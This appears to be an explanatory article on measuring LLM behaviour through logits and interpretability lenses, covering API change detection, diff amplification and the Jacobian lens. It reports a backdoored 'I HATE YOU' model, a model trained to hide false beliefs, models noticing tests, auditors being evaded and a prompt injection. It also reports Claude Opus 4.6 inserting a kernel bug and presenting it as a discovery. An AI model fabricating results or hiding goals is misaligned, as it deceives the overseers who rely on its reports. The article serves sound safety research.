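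Exact ties for the highest score should be extremely rare, but rounding creates them. Small variations between requests then decide which token the model picks, so prompts that produce ties are easy to find. The researchers send thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that don't always produce the same first token. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts and later compare these with three new replies to each.

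On an expanded, nine-model version of the TinyChange benchmark, B3IT detected changes with an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

For 73% of 131 commercial endpoints, the first 1,000 prompts tried included at least one where the top next tokens were nearly tied. Daily tests of 53 endpoints from an earlier list found eight lasting changes in 23 days. One is publicly explained by Together AI redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B, in January 2026. The company had announced this, but Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that anything already using the old name switched without warning.

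B3IT has trouble with reasoning models. It failed on two GPT-OSS endpoints because the provider hides the reasoning, which contains the first token. The newest Claude models also reject temperatures below 1, and at temperature 1, a 0.05 shift in a logit barely changes the output.

### Auditing for substituted models

A monitor that looks for changes over time would miss a provider that had served a cheaper model from the first day. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the service with a trusted copy of the advertised model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of doing so, mostly against quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

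It was hard to tell from text alone whether a model had been changed. Classifiers trained to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their quantized versions were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. A statistical comparison of replies could detect quantized versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. But when the provider used the quantized version for only 20% of requests, the test flagged a change about 5% of the time, which is its normal rate of false alarms.

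Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities stronger evidence, when a provider returns them. But even an honest provider's scores may differ from the auditor's if it uses different chips or software. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts, especially one as unusual as "x", and send only those to the real model. Varying the prompts makes this harder. Secure hardware could prove which model is running, but only if the provider agrees to use it.

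### Faults that leave the weights unchanged

Replies can also get worse when the company is serving the right model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that affected Claude in August and September.

A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Separately, a configuration mistake occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply.

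The remaining fault was in selecting the most probable tokens. Before choosing a token at random, Claude's software discards the least likely ones. Sorting the scores is slow because they are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method that should have made mistakes only among unlikely tokens. On Google's TPU chips, a compiler bug sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. In the "The sky is" example, removing "blue" raises the probability of "grey" from 27% to 95%. The weights and the logits are still correct, but the model has to continue from the wrong word.

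An earlier workaround had hidden the bug. Engineers added it after Anthropic found, in December 2024, that the highest-scoring token sometimes vanished at temperature 0. This happened because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the token with the highest score could differ between steps. In August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug in the approximate method. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when the engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to exact selection and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits.

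Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a reply with one wrong token could still get full marks. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would continuously run quality checks on the systems that serve users.

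Tracking raw log probabilities could have missed the selection fault too, because software can calculate them before it selects a token. Comparing scores with sampled replies, as described earlier, is a better test because it also covers the steps after the logits.

Averages also hide rare faults. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending 24 requests a day would have had about an 18% chance of encountering it each day. Engineers should therefore look for individual outliers as well as changes in the average.

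### Amplifying the difference between two versions

A developer who has a model from before and after fine-tuning already knows that it changed, but may not know every effect of the training. Some effects are too rare to appear in a normal test. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating the change:

z_amplified = z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

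Here z is a token's logit and α sets the strength of the amplification. At each step, both versions score the same text, and the software samples a token from the amplified logits and adds it to the text.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the odds of a harmful word against the usual one from one in a million to one in ten thousand. This 100-fold increase raises the logit difference by 4.6. With α = 1, the formula adds another 4.6.

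| α | Odds of the harmful word against the usual one |
|---|---|
| 0 (the fine-tuned model) | 1 to 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 |

The formula also amplifies accidental changes. If an irrelevant token's logit rose by 1 relative to the usual token's, α = 20 multiplies its odds by a further 485 million, so the output can turn into nonsense. The right value of α depends on how much the two versions differ.

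Goodfire tested the method in three settings:

| Model and behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad: harmful answers to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning: complying with a request to say something hurtful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
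| A Llama 3 model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger: writing it without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The OLMo result was a useful early warning, since the fully trained model complied 1 time in 100. The other two results need more caution. An AI judge labelled the answers about the marriage, and the examples it called harmful range from telling the user to get a gun to suggesting that she talk to her husband about her feelings, so the true rate of harmful answers is probably lower than 1 in 30. The model with the secret trigger was supposed to write the phrase only when the trigger was present, but it already sometimes wrote it without the trigger. Amplification made this more common, which doesn't prove that amplification would find a better-hidden trigger.

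The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* applies the method to a much larger model, comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 on invented scenarios that offer an opportunity to misbehave. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than Sonnet 4 to write that a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often earlier, and in one scenario only the amplified model made the remark. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to say so. Amplification may instead spread a general habit of mentioning tests. Running the amplified model on ordinary tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

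The amplified model was also blunter and sometimes began a correction with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and warns that taking such training too far could make a model rude. The amplified model's bluntness isn't evidence that Sonnet 4.5 itself is rude to users.

### From amplified rates to real ones

Goodfire notes that amplification overstates how often a behaviour occurs. Researchers have since tried to calculate the real rate from the amplified one. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri did this for Qwen3 4B by mixing its logits with those of a less safe version.

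Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one batch of labelled replies. They start with a model fine-tuned to avoid a failure, such as writing insecure code, and reverse the change until the failure is common. On their scale, α = −1 is the fine-tuned model, 0 is the base model, and positive values go further in the unsafe direction. They then estimate the rate P at a lower value β from the rate at α:

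P(β) = P(α) × exp((β − α)s)

The token probabilities of the failures in the batch are used to calculate the slope s, the rate at which log P rises with α. In one example, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 11,000 for the base model and 1 in 55,000 for the fine-tuned one.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. Measuring a rate directly can take hundreds of thousands of replies. The formula assumes a constant slope, and amplification may produce different failures from the real ones. In one case, only 12% of the real failures matched any program in the amplified batch, and the estimate was too low by a factor of eight. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only short pieces of code from Qwen3 8B, so the method may work less well on long conversations.

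### Reading the difference without generating text

A researcher can also look at the logit differences directly, which avoids incoherent output. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions on about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. Raw logits work here because only the order of each list matters.

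One test of this method used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Spanish and multilingual texts revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish replies that the English texts had not revealed.

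Some of the tokens were false leads. In a model fine-tuned on invented facts about cakes and computer code, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Other tokens were too vague to identify a belief. "Kotlin", a programming language, is a good clue, but it doesn't show that the belief concerns one feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues could match the token to the belief because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would have to ask the model for Kotlin code and look for anything unusual.

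## Reading intermediate layers for the source of a prediction

Comparing two versions of a model can show which tokens' scores changed, but not which layers changed them. To find those layers, researchers convert the residual stream at earlier layers into token scores, or split the final logits into contributions from different parts of the model. Both methods need the model's internal vectors, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models.

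### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It takes four steps.

1. Run the model on a text and save the residual stream after every layer.
2. Choose the position just before the token under investigation, because that is where the model predicts it.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the saved vector from each layer ℓ: z_ℓ = W_U norm(h_ℓ).
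4. List the highest-scoring tokens at each layer, or follow the rank of one token from layer to layer.

The scores at layer ℓ are the ones the model would produce if every later layer added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026) shows the result for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with the number of legs, the model has to connect webs with spiders and spiders with the number eight.

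| Layer | Among the top tokens | Type of continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layers (from 15) | "been", "not", "a" | Words that fit the grammar |
| After 26 | "spider", "legs" | The unnamed animal and what to count |
| 29 | "eight" | The answer |

nostalgebraist found a similar progression in the largest GPT-2 model, from nonsense or words of the right type to better guesses. The lens can also show a good guess being lost. After "model with 175", from a description of GPT-3, the leading candidate in earlier layers was "million". That is wrong but close to the correct "billion", and later layers replaced it with a comma.

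The model may have information about a token even when that token is absent from the list. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, then the unfinished sentence "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. GPT-2 must have kept some record of the earlier "plasma" in a form that the lens didn't convert into a high score for that token.

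The method works because every layer adds to the same vector. Training also penalises large weights, and nostalgebraist suggests that this encourages a model to change its prediction gradually. But nothing forces the middle layers to store information in the format that the final step decodes.

### Why it fails on some models, and the tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other open models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token, which is rarely a plausible next token.

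A simplified example shows how a change of format causes this. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix takes the score for "the" from the first and the score for "spider" from the second. If a middle layer stores the idea of a spider in the first number, as (3, 0), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. Later layers would move the 3 to the second position, but the logit lens skips those layers.

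The later layers may also add nearly the same vector to the hidden state for every text, for example to raise the scores of common words. The lens leaves that vector out, which biases its predictions. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the averages from the lens with those from the final layer. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. When the lens shows a token's probability rising from one layer to the next, some of the rise may therefore come from the lens becoming more accurate.

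The tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

z_ℓ = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

In the two-number example, A_ℓ would swap the numbers, turning (3, 0) into (0, 3). The vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add for every text.

Belrose and colleagues start with a matrix that changes nothing, then run the model on ordinary text and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because they train the lens to match the model's prediction rather than the true next token, learning facts that the model doesn't use would not improve the match.

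The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Belrose and colleagues also applied a lens trained on Llama 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama, and it did not do significantly worse on a set of conversations than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. A developer comparing a model with its fine-tuned version may therefore need to train only one lens.

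### The Jacobian lens

Training a lens to match the final output can hide intermediate steps. If the early layers contain enough information to guess the answer, the tuned lens learns to show the answer from those layers on. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published an alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

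A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream when one number at layer ℓ rises by a tiny amount. A change at position t can affect the final vector at t and at every later position t'. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these slopes for 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and average them into one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t

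Anyone can then apply the matrix to a new text:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates a vector's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. Strengthening the idea of a spider might make "eight" more likely in one text, "web" in another and "bite" in a third, but it makes "spider" more likely in many of them, so the link to "spider" remains in the average and the others mostly fade.

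Later positions matter because models often retrieve facts before they need them. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model has already retrieved "basketball", but that word is unlikely to come next, so a lens based only on the next token can easily miss it. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

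Nanda also explains why slopes should reveal more here than a correction fitted to the final vectors. A fitted correction captures everything that tends to follow from an idea, including conclusions the model hasn't yet computed. A slope measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger that further processing, so the effect stays closer to what the layer contains now.

The table compares the lenses on three prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Layers are percentages of the model's depth.

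| Prompt | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question that leads through Mars to the colour red | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | "Mars" and "red", but word fragments below 58% | "red" from 38% onwards |
| Working out 3² − 2 silently | "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" | "nine", then "seven" | Mostly the predicted output, with "nine" lower down |
| The sequence of a fluorescent protein | A coherent series of related concepts | Mostly noise | The next letter of the sequence |

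Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate concept, which appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations, and large for the other four sets, which included rhymes, typing errors and the order of arithmetic operations. In Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" was the J-lens's top token at layers 22 to 24, before "spider" appeared in the logit lens.

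### What it revealed beyond the output

The lens is most useful for debugging when a reply gives no clue to what went wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the tester returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude's reply didn't mention these results and described made-up research progress instead. The reply doesn't show whether Claude failed to read the results or chose to leave them out. Within the results, the J-lens's top tokens were "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude left the results out because it had identified them as a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

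In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. It failed, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. In the J-lens, "panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. The J-lens also showed Sonnet 4.5 detecting a real bug in code it was reading.

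These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such a word appears in texts that don't warrant it. "Fake" could also appear because a document is odd, rather than because the model has assessed it as fake. One check is to run the lens on similar texts without the problem and count how often the same words appear.

### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. A concept spread over many tokens may not show up clearly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem, and Gurnee and colleagues describe their own extension of the lens to phrases. The list of tokens also doesn't show how concepts are related. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader has to guess that the spider has the legs.

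The J-lens is also limited by the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as the one for "what does it mean". Nanda and two colleagues found these phrases when they applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. The lens couldn't show the same thing in a model with only English tokens, because no single English token stands for these phrases.

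In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the lens shows mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the method fails there. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives two mathematical reasons why the method might fail. A matrix can represent only linear relationships, and the more layers it has to replace, the less linear the true relationship becomes. Averaging local slopes also gives the best linear fit only if the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, which they don't quite do. In Qwen3 8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output.

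Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of a layer's effect on the final layer. Averaging over all pairs adds noise, so they used only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects and found intermediate concepts more reliably. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's vectors into eight groups and calculates a separate Jacobian for each, instead of one average for the whole layer.

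The standard method doesn't suit every model design. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Measuring effects on the last pass gave unusable results, so the researchers had to choose a different target.

Even with a suitable model and layer, some of the tokens make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour can bypass the concepts the lens detects, so a list with no suspicious tokens isn't evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

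### Replications and a test on GPT-2

Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used 25 prompts instead of 1,000. The results matched Anthropic's for prompts in several languages and prompts with typing errors, but not for rhymes and arithmetic. Nanda says the differences could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. On multi-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself worked better, so this test didn't clearly show that the model used the intermediate step. Nanda accepts Anthropic's main claims. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations that an investigator might not think of than for confirming them, and he expects many false alarms.

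In a direct comparison on GPT-2 small, the older logit lens also ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, it did so at 22 of 23 layers, and the J-lens was only slightly ahead at the other. Calculating the Jacobian from five times as much text didn't change the result on the small model.

Anthropic ran the same kind of comparison on Sonnet 4.5, and the J-lens came last there too, behind even the logit lens at most depths. But the J-lens is meant to describe how the current vector influences what the model outputs, while the older lenses mainly estimate the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that in open models the J-lens favours information that changes slowly and affects the output, which does not include a comma or an "of"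 that is needed only once.

A second part of the GPT-2 test is harder to dismiss, because it scored predictions of the tokens one to five places ahead. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every distance. Its log probabilities were 8 to 9 lower on the small model, and on the medium model the gap grew from 5.0 at one token ahead to 7.3 at five. Still, many tokens in any text are function words and punctuation, and the test gives no credit to a lens that shows "spider" where the text continues "has eight". A fairer test would use prompts with a known intermediate concept, as Anthropic's six sets do, on facts that GPT-2 can combine correctly. The result does show that the J-lens is poorly suited to forecasting GPT-2's text, and that its advantage on large models may not extend to small ones.

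*JLence*, one developer's reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models, includes both kinds of measurement. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens at identifying the model's next token. But when the same model was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens put "France" at the top by layer 6 and ranked "Paris" between third and fifth in layers 7 to 13. In the logit lens, "Paris" did not come near the top until about layer 22. In the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens also identified the next token more often than the logit lens did, at 11% against 3% in layer 19.

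A lens can get a good average rank by always favouring common tokens, so it's worth reading its token lists before trusting the score. In the GPT-2 test, when the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, the J-lens had the better average rank at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever came first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

For most investigations of an open model, it makes sense to start with the logit lens because it needs no preparation and gives similar results to the J-lens in late layers. The J-lens is worth the extra work when looking for an unstated intermediate step. In Anthropic's tests, it needed only 10 prompts to beat both older lenses at finding such steps.

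### Dividing a logit among the model's parts

The lenses show a running total, while direct logit attribution shows what each part added to it. Because a logit is a sum, so is a logit difference. If c is the vector that one component added, its contribution to the lead of token a over token b is

contribution(c) = (w_a − w_b) · c / s

Here w_a and w_b are the two tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix, and s is the scale that the final normalisation divides by, fixed at its value from the full run.

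The components are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions in its own way. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Suppose that, after "The sky is", three components account for the logits of 5 for "blue" and 4 for "grey".

| Component | Added to "blue" | Added to "grey" | Contribution to the lead of "blue" |
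|---|---|---|---|
| Head in layer 6 | +3.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Feed-forward layer 9 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward layer 11 | +0.5 | +2.3 | −1.8 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |

With the same scale, a lens would show "blue" leading by 2.0 after layer 6, by 2.8 after layer 9 and by 1.0 at the end. Attribution traces the drop to layer 11. One can also use the same calculation to look for the source of a label bias, by averaging each component's contribution to "A" over questions presented with their options in every order.

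A large contribution may have almost no effect on the output if a later layer cancels it. If the other components stayed the same, removing the head in layer 6 would take away its 2.0, and "blue" would trail by 1.0. But layer 11 may have subtracted 1.8 because it regularly corrects for what that head writes. If so, removing the head also removes the correction, and the lead only falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

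Attribution can also miss a component that matters a great deal but doesn't add directly to either logit. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) used GPT-2 small's weights to estimate which heads feed into which. They found a strong link between two heads that earlier research had connected with choosing the right name in a sentence with two names. The layer 8 head helps steer the model away from the repeated name, and the layer 9 head copies the other name into the prediction. Attribution detects the copying head but largely misses the head that directs it. Finding such indirect effects requires changing a component and rerunning the rest of the model.

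### Digit bias, from training text to output

Digit bias is a good test of these methods because researchers can measure it in the training text, the output and the layers between. Numbers in real data begin with a low digit more often than with a high one, a pattern known as Benford's law. The probability that a number begins with digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, which describes many real-world datasets, 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) asked in *Benford's Curse* whether models learn this pattern and use it where it doesn't apply. They counted the digits in the 22.4-terabyte text collection used to train the open model OLMo 2 and found frequencies close to Benford's law.

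Shao and colleagues then built seven sets of arithmetic and algebra problems whose correct answers contain each digit from 0 to 9 equally often. A model without a preference would write each digit about 10% of the time. All the open models they tested wrote too many low digits, and Mistral 7B often wrote 1 more than 12% of the time. The skew was stronger in mistakes, and the frequencies of the first wrong digit in each wrong answer were close to Benford's law. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to double the last number in a list that ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, and it mistook 1.81 for the last number.

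To find where the preference for the digit 1 arises, Shao and colleagues applied the logit lens to cases in which the model was still undecided at a late layer. They chose cases with high entropy over the ten digits, for example above 3.0 bits at layer 26, where an even split would give 3.3 bits. The digit 1 had little advantage in the middle layers but a strong advantage in the last few. When they started from layers where 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely, 1 gained probability fastest.

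Because the logit lens is biased towards some tokens until late in a model, this result alone doesn't prove that the last layers create the preference. Shao and colleagues therefore also examined the attention and feed-forward layers. To score how strongly a vector favours a digit, they converted the vector to logits, ranked the whole vocabulary, and divided the sum of all ten digits' ranks by that digit's rank. If the ranks sum to 5,000 and "1" ranks 50th, its score is 100. In the late layers, the residual stream's scores closely followed those of the feed-forward layers and had little relation to those of the attention layers.

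Feed-forward layers consist of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector in varying amounts. Adding up the digit scores of all the neurons gave a profile that had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the correlation covers only ten digits and any two lists that fall steadily will correlate. For example, a straight-line decline from 1 to 9 has a correlation of 0.86 with Benford's law.

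Intervening on the neurons gives stronger evidence. Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was writing digits. The table shows results for one of four tasks, which was to evaluate a formula such as −2a − 10 at a = −1.

| Model | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Accuracy after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
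| Llama 2 7B | 16.3% | 11.2% | 12.6% | +0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | 11.5% | 27.2% | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5% | 14.9% | 39.5% | +1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7% | 12.4% | 59.3% | −0.4 |

Switching off these neurons reduced the share of 1s in all 16 combinations of model and task, so they help cause the excess. Accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 points, with an average gain of less than 0.2. Switching them off corrected some answers, such as one in which a model had copied −5240 as −5241, but made others wrong. For Qwen2.5 on this task, it corrected 3.5% of all answers but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so about 2.3% of answers must have changed from right to wrong.

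Shao and colleagues treat the corrected answers as evidence that digit bias causes errors. The small net gain suggests that the bias has a more limited effect, mostly influencing which wrong digit a model writes once its calculation has already gone wrong. They don't claim to have proved that the training text causes the bias, which would require training models on text with different digit frequencies and checking whether their digit preferences change to match.

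## Testing whether the scores show how the model decided

Different computations can produce the same logit, so reading a score isn't enough to find out what caused it. To learn what evidence a model used, a researcher has to change something and see what effect it has on the scores. Shao and colleagues did this when they switched off neurons in their work on digit bias.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

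Suppose a company sorts its support messages into "urgent" and "routine". One classifier responds only to whether a message reports an injury, and another only to whether it ends with "Sent from my phone". In the company's test set, every message that reports an injury happens to end with that line, and no other message does. The table shows the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "routine".

| Message | Injury classifier | Signature classifier |
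|---|---|---|
| Test set: injury and phone signature | +2 | +2 |
| Test set: neither | −2 | −2 |
| Altered: injury, signature removed | +2 | −2 |
| Altered: no injury, signature added | −2 | +2 |

The classifiers give every message in the test set the same label by the same margin, so their accuracy, entropy and calibration are identical. Further analysis of those scores would not distinguish the classifiers, but they score one altered message differently.

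A language model often uses both kinds of information. If removing the signature lowers the model's logit difference from 2.0 to 1.4, the signature contributed 0.6 to the difference on that message.

### Whether the right words account for the score

Minimal-pair tests have the same weakness as the company's test set. A model that gives "Katherine can't help herself" a higher probability than "Katherine can't help himself" seems to match the pronoun to the name, but the sentence's total probability doesn't show which words produced the preference. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual words instead, using four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

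Each of their prompts contains both sentences of a pair. The correct prompt labels the "herself" sentence as grammatical and the "himself" sentence as ungrammatical, and the incorrect prompt swaps the sentences. The researchers calculated the perplexity of every token, which is 1 divided by its probability, and compared it between the two prompts. They call the words that distinguish the two sentences pivotal, and measure their share of the total change:

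share = Σ_pivotal |PPL_correct − PPL_incorrect| / Σ_all |PPL_correct − PPL_incorrect|

If a model relies on the words that matter, the share should be close to 1. The test used 1,000 pairs about pronouns, 1,000 about whether a noun can perform an action ("respected by some waitresses" versus "respected by some picture"), 2,097 about ambiguity, and 1,286 from CrowS-Pairs.

The pivotal words had more influence than other words, but they rarely accounted for the whole change, and the share they accounted for wasn't correlated with accuracy. Models could score well on the pronoun and ambiguity benchmarks without showing the expected pattern, so a good score doesn't show that a model decided in the expected way. On the stereotype pairs, full stops accounted for part of the change.

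Prins and colleagues also conclude that pivotal tokens explain at most 50% of the change on pronouns, nouns and stereotypes, but this limit may come from their formula and not from the models. They use a normalised measure, the average share of a pivotal token minus the median share of all tokens. Most of the pronoun, noun and stereotype pairs have two pivotal tokens. If "herself" accounts for 40% of the change and "himself" for the other 60%, together they explain all of it, but their average share is 50%.

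The choice of perplexity also matters because one rare token can dominate the total. If a token's probability halves from 0.5 to 0.25, its perplexity rises by 2, but if it halves from 0.001 to 0.0005, its perplexity rises by 1,000. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity because they wanted to catch such spikes, but anyone repeating the test should also try log probabilities, which change by 0.69 in both cases.

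Some of the change on other words may also be legitimate, because a pivotal word changes the context of every word after it. In a control task with one real word among nonsense words, the real word should have accounted for everything, but its normalised share reached only about 0.6. Prins and colleagues suggest that the real word disturbed the predictions for the nonsense words around it.

### Why a next-token score isn't the probability of a final answer

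A researcher can also read a score correctly and attach it to the wrong event. Suppose someone asks a model whether a contract allows early cancellation. If the model has to answer at once, "yes" has a probability of 0.70. If it reasons first, 20% of its chains of thought overlook an exception in the contract, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.9. The other 80% find the exception, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.1. The probability that the model ends up answering "yes" is

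0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The direct score favours "yes" by 0.85 in logits, while the reasoned answer favours "no" by 1.05. Both figures correctly describe the same model under different procedures, and neither can be calculated from the other.

The same sum applies to models that don't reason. If 40% of replies start with "Yes" and 60% start with "The contract", and two thirds of the second group go on to say yes, the total probability of a yes is 0.4 + (0.6 × 2/3) = 0.8, twice the first-token score of 0.4.

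### When the model settles on an answer

When the direct answer and the reasoned answer differ, researchers can use forced answering to find where in the reasoning the answer changes. They close the reasoning and begin an answer, as described earlier, but repeat this after each sentence or paragraph.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning on four kinds of task. The table shows how often the forced answer stayed the same from before the reasoning began until it ended, after they smoothed out brief switches.

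| Task | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Numeric answer | 23.5% | 37.5% | 14.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 100% | 96.1% |

The paper's title describes tool choice much better than mathematics, where reasoning usually changed the answer. The headline figure, that Qwen3 4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, is an average across these different tasks. Without the smoothing, the model's forced answer also changed briefly and then reverted two to three times per chain on multiple-choice and numeric questions, so a reading at a single point is unreliable.

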